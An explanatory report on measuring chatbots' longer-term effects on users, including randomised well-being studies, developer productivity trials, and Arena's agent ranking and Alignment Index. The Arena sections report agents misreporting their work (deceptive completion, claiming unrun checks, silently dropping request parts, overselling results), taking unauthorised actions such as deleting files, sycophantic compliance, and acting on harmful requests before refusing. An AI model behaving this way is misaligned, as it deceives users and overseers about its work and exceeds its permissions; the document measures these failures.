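Training on outcomes was apparently still unusual as of August 2026. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that developers mostly train on preferences from a single session, because these are cheap to collect and easy to optimise. It attributes the lack of longer-term measures partly to companies wanting satisfied users who keep using the product, and partly to the difficulty of turning delayed outcomes, which appear after the user has acted on an answer, into the frequent feedback that training requires. If an outcome appears after twenty conversations, a developer still has to work out which conversations helped.

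A simulation that can run the same situation several times makes this easier. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a test in which a language model runs a simulated small business and is scored on the money it makes. The researchers replay the records of an earlier run up to a morning between day 60 and day 85, then let the model continue from there four times. All four continuations share the same history and future chance events, so any difference in earnings comes from the model's decisions rather than luck with customers.

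Better instructions also improved results in the test before any training on outcomes. With the researchers' starting prompt, Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, beat the earlier run 8.3% of the time. After the researchers added advice about wholesalers and formulas for estimating demand on days when the shop had run out of stock, the model beat the earlier run 37.5% of the time, and its average return rose by $959, give or take $332. A comparison of outcomes can therefore favour one variant just because it had a better prompt, so a developer should give all the variants equally good instructions.

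Replay works here because a program can calculate what happens to the business next. It is much harder to calculate what a person will do after advice about a quarrel with a friend, or how they will feel about it a month later, so a developer has to follow real users to find out.

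## Studies that check what happened to users afterwards

Several research teams have followed people for days or weeks after they used a chatbot. To choose between chatbot variants this way, a developer would randomly assign people to them, collect ratings straight away and measure again later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and the University of Oxford came close to this in a month-long experiment on how warm a chatbot should be.

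### Appeal that fades with use

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector to make five variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A steering vector is a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector at full strength made the model so warm and personal that it claimed experiences it had never had. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers call the warm variants relationship-seeking and the cold ones relationship-avoiding.

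They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the variants. Each person talked to one variant about either personal matters or British politics, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People rated the model after each conversation and answered questions about attachment each week. The table compares the two kinds of variant on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
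|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People gradually tired of the warm variants, whose ratings for being engaging fell by 0.17 points per conversation, and grew to like the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19. At that rate, an A/B test lasting two working weeks would have shown the warm variants ahead by an average of about 9 points, more than twice their lead at the end of the month. If the trend had continued linearly, the lead would have disappeared after about twelve more conversations, although the trend might well have levelled off first.

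So people did prefer warmth, but less than the early ratings suggested. A developer choosing by engagement would have picked a warm variant on either the first day or the last. The moderately warm variant, with the pattern at half strength, was the most engaging overall and also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same kind of behaviour and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with the pattern at 0.28 of full strength.

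In this experiment, the ratings depended more on which question people were asked than on when they were asked it. People rated both kinds of variant about equally helpful throughout the four weeks. A developer who had asked whether the model was helpful, instead of whether it was engaging, would have had no reason to prefer warmth even at the start.

People's opinions of a chatbot can also change as they keep using it, even if the chatbot stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships once a day for five days. One version remembered nothing between sessions, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire. People's views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, and less because of personalisation. A developer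 who compares this month's ratings of a new version with last month's ratings of the old one could therefore mistake familiarity for a change in quality. To avoid this, the developer has to run both versions at the same time.

### Whether people were better off

Kirk and colleagues also gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month. Warm variants left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation but had no detectable effect on health over the month. The difference between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects in the general population.

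The evidence of dependence is less clear. The researchers looked for people who grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less, and found this pattern in 23% of participants. Random variation in ratings would also produce some of these cases, so the comparison between variants is more informative. About one more person fitted the pattern for every 23 who used a warm variant instead of a cold one (p = .025, one-sided test). At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, with no significant difference between warm and cold variants.

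People who discussed personal matters for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. This may be because the political conversations helped, not because the personal ones did harm. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the questionnaires again a month later. The politics group had better emotional health than these people, and the personal group had about the same. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

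In AISI's other study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

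People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation. By the follow-up, the groups' well-being was about the same (a difference of −0.02 on a combined score, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

The control group was essential for interpreting the results. People who followed the chatbot's advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies, and that gap was, if anything, larger (0.17 compared with 0.11). People who are ready to make changes may both follow suggestions and feel better later, whatever the suggestion. Without the hobby comparison, a company could easily present the improvement as proof that the advice works. Around 6 to 8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, and the rates were about the same in every group. Without a control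 group, the researchers might have blamed the advice for these worse symptoms.

Luettgau and colleagues also tested eight combinations of instructions for the chatbot. Telling it to emphasise safety or to give specific, practical steps did not detectably affect whether people followed the advice or how they felt later. Giving it personal details about the user raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05. A change of prompt can therefore have a measurable effect weeks after a single conversation, though even the personalised advice left people no better off than a chat about hobbies.

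The study is also a rare test of how well immediate reactions predict later behaviour. People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report having done so. Participants were also more likely to follow advice they found surprising. Their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. To predict whether people will act on an answer, a developer might do better to ask about their plans than about the answer's quality, though this wouldn't show whether acting on it was wise.

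### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a month-long study that linked heavy use of ChatGPT with worse outcomes. The researchers didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, so this link doesn't show that chatbots make users lonely, though people often cite the study as evidence that they do.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned people to one of nine conditions. Each condition paired a way of using the chatbot (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject the participant chose). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic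 use, such as compulsive use.

The March 2025 version of the paper reported some differences between the conditions after adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot. That adjustment can mislead, because the condition itself may affect how long people use the chatbot. Suppose an engaging voice leads moderately lonely people to talk for an hour a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among people who use the chatbot for an hour a day, the voice users will then be less lonely than the text users, even if the voice did not reduce their loneliness.

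*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports in its revised abstract that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but lonely people may also have turned to the chatbot more. The study also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it.

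The absence of an effect is also less certain here than in the AISI experiment. With 981 people split among three ways of talking, each group had about 327. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, before any gain in precision from adjusting for people's starting scores. The study could easily have missed smaller effects.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media reports that the same laboratory also questioned more than 2,000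 people every quarter for a year and found that those who reported using chatbots more were lonelier. This is a correlation, like the link with heavy use in the MIT study.

These findings matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for company, but they give a developer little help in choosing between two versions. Both versions could be no better than keeping a journal and still differ from each other.

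### Work that can be timed or undone

When people report how they feel at two different times, neither report is simply right or wrong, but programmers' impressions of how long their work took can be checked against measured times. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

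The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after finishing, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%). These were skilled people judging their own work after hours of use, and they mistook a slowdown for a speedup. Staff who say in a vibe check that a new model makes them faster could be making the same mistake.

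The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far more capable. In February 2026 METR reported early results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Between 30 and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks.

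Code written quickly may have to be undone later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later undone did not rise.

The stable share of changes reverted is better evidence of quality than a programmer's reaction to a suggestion, or Microsoft's count of how many accepted characters survive five minutes. But if that share stays at 2%, a team that doubles its changes from 100 a month to 200 also doubles its reversals, from two to four. The share also leaves out faults that nobody notices and faults that developers repair with a further change. If reviewers can't keep up, as the paper's title suggests, some faults may take longer to find.

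Both studies compare working with AI to working without it, or with less of it. An AI developer could use the same measures to compare two model versions, by randomly assigning programmers to one or the other and measuring how much of each version's code is still in place after a month.

### Asking again after the user has acted

Most advice leaves no record of how it turned out, as a reverted code change does, so a developer has to ask the user. *Position* recommends tracking regret, clarity and progress towards goals, some of which psychologists already measure with tested questionnaires. It is hard to know when to ask, because a user may take a trip months after discussing it but cook a recipe the same evening.

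Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose waiting for a sign that the user has acted. They built BITE, an extension for the Chrome browser that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It works as follows:

1. A language model sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or job applications, or into none of them.
2. If the conversation fits a topic, a small window asks the user to rate the answer on qualities such as usefulness, accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.
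3. The extension then checks emails that the user opens in Gmail. It looks for one on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a chat about a holiday.
4. When it finds a match, it shows the user the original conversation, asks whether the answer influenced their decision and invites them to rate it again.

To protect privacy, the extension keeps the user's browsing history (the sites, page titles and times) on their own computer. At each second rating, it shares only the relevant history from between the conversation and the email, and only if the user agrees. Three of the eight people who tried the system wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

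The topic sorting may be harder to keep private. The researchers describe it as running locally, but they used a 70-billion-parameter model, which needs more memory than most personal computers have. In a wider release, conversations and emails would probably have to leave the user's machine unless a much smaller model could sort them.

In a two-week trial, eight participants had 182 recorded conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 and rising in 8. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 cases and rose in 3. Relevance ratings changed most often, but in both directions.

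The drop in trust was barely statistically significant (p = .045), and it may be due to chance, since it was the only significant change among the five qualities reported. The results also depend on very few people. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the p-value was .068, which is what this test gives when there are only four people and all four moved the same way. The researchers therefore seem to have counted people rather than conversations. That is the right choice, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it leaves little data.

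Interviews give a better idea of why people changed their minds. One participant, an estate agent, had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described. A colleague replied that the policy no longer existed, and the participant lowered the rating.

BITE's method for matching emails to conversations needs work, because a short confirmation of a long conversation will never trigger a second rating. BITE divides the number of different words that the email and the conversation share by the number of different words in the two combined, and requires a result above 0.5. If a conversation contains 200 different words and a booking confirmation contains 60, the result can't exceed 60/200, or 0.3, even if every word in the email also appears in the conversation. In the trial, 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, where an email is a poor sign of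 how things turned out.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of being asked twice. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how often chatbots affirm the user. A larger trial could ask half the users for a second rating after a matching event and the other half after a similar delay with no event. If ratings fell equally in both groups, the outcomes probably weren't the cause.

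### Which studies compare versions

Only some of these studies can show that one version of a model leads to better results than another.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Versions of a chatbot? | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Five levels of warmth | Yes | Four weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Eight prompts, and a chat about hobbies | Yes | Two to three weeks |
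| Akbulut and colleagues | Two kinds of personalisation, and none | Yes | Five days |
| Fang and colleagues | Text and two voices, and three kinds of conversation | Partly | Four weeks |
| UBC | A chatbot, another student and a journal | No | Two weeks |
| METR | Tasks with and without AI | No | End of each task |
| He and colleagues | Developers' output as AI use grew | No | Later reversals |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Two ratings of the same answer | No | About two days |

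The researchers designed the versions in the first three rows to differ in a particular way, so the later effects of real finalists would probably be harder to detect.

### Dropout and small effects

People who stop using a chatbot often don't answer the last questionnaire, and they may be the ones it served worst. This can make a worse version look better. Suppose version A makes 20 of 100 users lonelier, and 15 of those 20 leave before the final survey. Among the 85 users who remain, 5 are lonelier, or 6%. Version B makes only 10 of 100 users lonelier, but nobody leaves, so its figure is 10%.

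Random assignment doesn't prevent bias from dropout, because people leave after they are assigned. In the MIT and OpenAI study, only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished (39%). In the AISI studies, 89% completed the month-long experiment and about 95% returned for the advice follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues paid a higher hourly rate for the second session and checked that dropout didn't differ between groups. A company that emails its users a survey should expect a much lower response rate, so it should also compare things it can observe for everyone, such as returns, refunds or reverted code.

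Other events in people's lives, such as a promotion or an illness in the three weeks after a conversation about a career, make a small effect harder to detect. They don't favour either version in a large randomised study, because they should be about equally common in each group. A study needs about 6,300 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the largest difference in emotional health that the month-long AISI experiment did not rule out. A developer would have to recruit about 6,600 people per version if 95% of them stayed in the study, or around 16,000 if 39% did.

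A study needs even more people to detect harm that affects only a small share of users. If 7% of users become noticeably more depressed or anxious over a few weeks with one version and 8% do with another, a study needs about 10,900 people on each version to have the same chance of finding the difference. If a company moved 100 million users from the first version to the second, a million more of them would become noticeably more depressed or anxious.

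## Arena's ranking of agents by what happens in a session

Detecting small effects takes thousands of users per version. Arena has that many users, but it observes them only while they work. On 4 June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as web search or a command line. Users bring their own work to the site's Agent Mode, and Arena scores the models on what happens in those sessions, without asking anyone to vote between two answers.

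In one week before the launch, Arena (2026) recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images or video. The average session included about 16 tool calls. Arena reports that users asked for a finished product in 45% of opening messages and let the agent run on its own in another 14%. If that week's sessions were split evenly among the 18 models in the first ranking, each would have about 7,100.

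### From a session to a score

Arena picks a model at random for each session and doesn't reveal which one, even afterwards. Random assignment keeps any model from getting easier tasks or more patient users on average. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of recorded coding sessions, found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of them. Each model in that study had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

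The launch announcement mentioned file downloads among the signals, but Arena doesn't score them. It started with five other signals and has since changed some of them. (Bash is a program that runs typed commands.)

| Signal | Scoring at launch | Scoring in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion, at first called confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | The same |
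| Praise vs complaint | Success if explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints | The same |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the fix after correcting the agent | Every turn that Arena can judge, with extra weight on repeated corrections |
| Bash reliability, at first called bash recovery | Commands needed to recover from an error, with a penalty for giving up | Failed commands as a share of all commands |
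| Tool hallucination | Failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Not among the four signals in the overall score |

For each signal, Arena compares a model's sessions with the average model's:

effect = weighted average result of the model's sessions − weighted average result of all sessions

Arena weights each session by the chance its model would have had of being chosen in an even split, divided by its actual chance. Suppose Arena sends half its sessions to model A and a quarter each to B and C, and users confirm success in 70% of A's sessions, 60% of B's and 50% of C's. The plain average is 62.5%, because A has more sessions. The weighted average is 60%, so A's effect is +10 points. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight.

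A model's effect can change without any change to the model itself. If model D joins with a success rate of 80%, the average rises to 65% and A's effect falls to +5.

Arena then averages the effects on all the signals, with equal weights, and calls the result net improvement. In the first ranking, it ranged from +10.7% for GPT 5.5 at its high reasoning setting to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. The figure combines clicks, comments and command errors, so +10.7% doesn't mean that users of GPT 5.5 finished 10.7% more tasks. Even with equal weights, signals on which models differ more have more influence on the ranking. If models differ by 20 points on praise and by 2 points on invented tools, praise has ten times as much effect.

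The method suits developers choosing between versions because it can compare settings of a single model. On 13 August, Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% on its high reasoning setting and +11.95% on its maximum setting. The median cost per task was $1.78 on high and $3.31 on maximum.

### No credit for avoiding mistakes

The first steerability score covered only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Arena explains that each mistake gave a model another opportunity to score, while answers that needed no correction didn't count. Extra opportunities raise a pass rate only if the additional mistakes are easy to fix.

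Suppose model A needs correcting on 40 of 100 turns and fixes 36 of those mistakes at once. Model B needs correcting on 10 of 100 turns, all hard ones, and fixes 7. The old rule counted only the turns that needed correcting, so A would score 90% and B 70%, although A's users had to step in four times as often. If every turn counts and a turn that needs correcting is a failure, A scores 60% and B scores 90%. Arena made a change of this kind on 30 September, after noticing that the newest models needed fewer corrections and got no credit for it.

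The bash score had the same flaw. It measured how many turns a model took to recover from an error, so sessions without errors didn't count. If a model made ten errors in 100 commands and recovered from each with its next command, its average recovery took one command. A model that made one error and needed three more commands to recover scored worse, although only three of its 100 commands failed. On 12 October Arena switched to failures per command, which gives these models rates of 10% and 3%.

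Arena had also been misidentifying errors. Its simple rules counted searches that correctly found nothing as errors, and missed failures inside a chain of commands when the last command worked. Any successful command after an error counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated. Arena now uses a language model to judge what each command was for and whether the agent caused the failure.

Random assignment didn't prevent either flaw. It makes all of A's sessions comparable with all of B's, but the sessions in which A made a mistake may differ from those in which B did. The MIT and OpenAI study adjusted for hours of use, which raised a similar problem because the type of chatbot could affect how long people used it. A developer can avoid the problem by scoring every session it assigned, including those where nothing went wrong.

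Task completion may still be a vulnerable measure because it depends on which users click. If satisfied users approve and annoyed users close the window, a score based only on clicks will overrate a model that drives people away. Failures per command can also mislead. An agent that makes five errors in 50 commands can halve its failure rate by adding 50 trivial commands that succeed, without improving the result.

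According to Arena, the highest net improvement rose from +12.19% in August to +20.35% for Claude Opus 5.5 after both revisions. New models had arrived and the formulas had changed, so this rise doesn't measure progress. The questions and answers on Arena's help page, updated on 18 November, still describe bash reliability as the number of retries after an error (Arena, 2026), so readers also need to check which definition applies.

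Since 18 November, Arena has reported agent scores on a new scale, with separate rankings for different kinds of work. Arena's *Coding Index* (22 November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 1,346 points, Fable 1,338 and Opus 1,334, so the three are nearly equal for a developer who cares mainly about whether users confirm that the work is done. Fable's overall lead over Opus therefore comes almost entirely from praise, steerability and bash reliability. The median coding task took an hour and cost $33.11 with Fable, compared with 26 minutes and $8.60 with Opus.

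### Votes and sessions in the same week

0dev's *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* (2026) describes a ranking based on votes on text answers, from the same week as the agent ranking of 13 August.

| Model | Rank by votes on text | Rank by agent sessions | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 2 | +12.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 13 | +6.89% |
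| Qwen3.8 Max | 8 | 11 | +7.61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 or lower | 1 | +12.19% |

Opus 5 had been on the text leaderboard since late July, and voters ranked it below Opus 4.6, which was about six months old. In working sessions, Opus 5 was well ahead. An undated list from Arena gives Fable 5 1,506 points and Opus 4.6 1,505 on text votes, so voters would be almost equally likely to choose either. In the agent ranking, those two models were 5.1 points apart.

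Different settings may explain some of this. The text rankings list Opus 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, while the agent ranking gives no setting for it. But in the agent ranking, the high setting added only 0.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.4 for GPT 5.5.

Earlier vote-based rankings also ordered the models differently. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), compiled from votes as of 8 April, placed Gemini 3.1 Pro third, GPT 5.4 High sixth and GLM 5.1 fourteenth. Eight weeks later, the first agent ranking placed GPT 5.4 High third (+8.9%), GLM 5.1 eighth (+3.4%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro ninth (+1.4%).

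A developer choosing a model for agent work should therefore not rely on text votes. Answering a question and building a website take different skills, so the rankings could disagree even if the voters judged well. To find out how much the scoring method matters, Arena would have to collect votes and session signals on the same tasks.

Like Arena's votes, the agent ranking relies mostly on users' judgments. Task completion and praise are users' opinions, and steerability depends on whether the user accepts the agent's work. Only bash reliability doesn't depend on the user's approval. Agent users do have better evidence than most voters, since they can open the website or run the program before they approve it.

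Steerability may encourage sycophancy. After a correction, agents sounded assertive 26% of the time, but they declined to make the change only 2.7% of the time and argued that the user was wrong 1.4% of the time, according to Arena's launch post. For example, a user might tell an agent to leave refunds out of a sales report, which makes sales look too high. If the agent complies, the user is satisfied and the turn probably counts as a success, but the user may reject the answer if the agent objects.

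### Failures that users may not notice

Users can't mark down a failure that the agent hides from them. When a request had several parts, agents covered all of them 58% of the time, left one incomplete 34% of the time and dropped one without telling the user 8% of the time. A user who doesn't notice the missing part may well click "approve".

On 8 October Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which counts three kinds of failure in real sessions:

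- **Unauthorised action:** the agent goes beyond the user's request or permissions, for example by deleting files without permission.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims that a task is complete when it isn't.

The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena found that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and that newer generations generally did better. Even leading models sometimes reported checks they had never run.

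These counts track accuracy more closely than approval does, because a false claim counts against the agent even if the user believed it. But rare failures are hard to compare between models. If the sessions were split evenly, each model would have about 3,300, and a failure rate of 2% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Models with true rates of 2% and 2.5% would usually be too close to tell apart.

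Ninety thousand long sessions are probably too many for people to read, so the counts presumably depend on a language model, whose mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose this judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound sessions. If a model fails in 2% of sessions, the judge flags 3.8% of them, and just over half of those flags are false. If another model fails half as often, the judge still flags 2.9% of its sessions. Adding more sessions wouldn't restore the true two-to-one difference. Arena would need people to check a sample of flagged and unflagged sessions for each model, especially since automated judges tend to rate their own answers higher.

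An automated judge can evaluate an application better by using it than by reading about it. In November, Arena tested agents that do this. Training a model only on their evaluations raised its Arena score by 50 points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 57%. This shows that the agents reward applications people prefer, but it doesn't directly test whether the applications work correctly.

Arena's newest agent ranking, published on 3 December, uses a sealed test environment instead of live sessions. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one to 15 downloadable models five times. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Some began to act before refusing in words, which a judge reading only the final answer would miss.

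### Downloads, switched models and the end of the session

Users downloaded more than 50,000 workspaces and files in the week before the launch. A download shows that someone wanted the file, perhaps to test it. One user who built a screen-time tracker for children downloaded the workspace repeatedly while revising it. Arena also added a way to download files from sessions that have become unusable, so a developer who counted downloads as successes would reward some failed sessions.

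Breakdowns complicate the other signals too. If a response is likely to fail and break the session, Arena may switch models partway through. If the original model then gets credit for the finished task, its failure doesn't show up in the ranking. If Arena drops such sessions, the record is missing some of the original model's worst results. The safest rule is to keep the session under the original model and count the switch as a failure.

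Even a careful user approves the work before relying on it. A spreadsheet can look right during the session and give the wrong total days later, when a colleague adds rows, but the session signals would still record a success. In product experiments, early measurements like these that stand in for a later outcome are called surrogates.

Arena could observe some of those outcomes in coding sessions. Since August, users have been able to connect a GitHub repository, where the agent submits its changes for review. With the user's permission, Arena could check whether reviewers accepted each change and whether the code was still there a month later. For a spreadsheet or research summary, it could ask the user a week later whether they had found a mistake.

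## Long-running product experiments and a protocol for choosing a model version

Companies that run websites dealt with late outcomes long before chatbots were common. Google's search advertising team had to consider them when deciding how many ads to show. Extra ads bring in more clicks straight away, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which the team calls ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the team measured this learning and what Google did about it.

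### How Google measured what users had learned

Running an A/B test for several months isn't enough to isolate what users have learned. If one group sees more ads, its clicks differ from the other group's both because there are more ads on the page today and because these users have had months to grow tired of them. The first effect is often much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the site. The team found it basically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

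Instead, they changed the experiment by showing both groups the same pages for a while after the test ended. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had experienced during the test. The drawback of this "post-period" is that it gives no result until the test is over.

To track users' learning as it happened, the team added a second experiment. Each day they showed the extra ads to a new random set of browsers, which had almost always seen the ordinary pages before, and compared them with browsers that had been getting the extra ads since the start. Both sets saw the same kind of page that day, but only users in the second set had had time to get used to it.

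Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. An invented example shows how this can mislead a short test. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 10% at once, but users eventually become 12% less willing to click. If the learning has a time constant of 60 days, clicks after t days, relative to their old level, are

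1.10 × (1 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−t/60)))

After two weeks, clicks are still 7% above the old level. The gain disappears after about 85 days, and in the long run clicks are 3% below where they started.

Google's studies usually lasted about three months. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the team used them to build a model that predicts long-term learning from short-term measures. The team found that this learning depended on the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. In 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures.

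An AI developer could also use a post-period. After two groups of users had each spent a month with a different version of a model, the developer could give both groups the same version and include a few answers with known errors. If the group that had used the more flattering version caught fewer of the errors than the other group, its members would have learned to trust the model too much.

### How often short tests get the direction wrong

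Reversals like the one in the example seem uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that long-run effects usually have the same sign as short-run ones. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

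The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and the controls on clickbait and on pages full of ads mattered most. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than among users without the change. Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results. They put more effort into refining their searches at first, then gradually came back less often.

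Flattery, like clickbait, appeals immediately and may disappoint later, so the 95% figure for Netflix is limited reassurance to a developer choosing between chatbot versions. The platforms found some of these reversals with a holdout group, a set of users the company keeps on the old version for a long time to measure lasting effects. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used an existing nine-year holdout at Facebook as an experiment on advertising.

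However, these experiments mostly measured how much people used a product, and a chatbot can keep people coming back without helping them. In OpenAI's short A/B test, HH did better on both immediate preference and daily return. If users had kept returning for the same reasons, HH would also have done better in a two-year holdout that measured only return visits. A long experiment can capture effects that appear later, but the developer still has to choose an outcome that reflects whether users benefit.

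### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Few companies can wait years for each decision, so they try to predict late outcomes from surrogates. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. Let Y be the late outcome, S the early measures and X what the researcher knew about each person beforehand. The surrogate index is the expected late outcome for someone with given values of S and X:

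index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. In older data that include the late outcome, fit a regression that predicts Y from S and X.
2. Run the new experiment only long enough to observe S, and use the regression to predict Y for each participant.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

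The estimate is right if three conditions hold. The experiment must assign people at random, or in a way the researcher can adjust for. The relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old data and the new experiment. And the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, with no hidden factor that influences both. Under this last condition, called surrogacy, once you know a person's S and X, knowing which group they were in doesn't help you predict Y.

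Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The experiment randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, with employment records covering nine years. Over the full period, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. To check whether they could have estimated this effect much earlier, the researchers fitted the regression on 13,725 people from three other Californian sites, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters as surrogates.

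| Early data used | Effect so far, taken as the long-term effect | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| All 36 quarters (actual effect) | 6.4 points | – |

Someone who assumed after a year and a half that the early effect would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%, while the index was within half a point of the actual effect. The index was based on how well early employment tends to predict later employment at the other sites. With only one quarter of data, though, the index was further off than the simple estimate.

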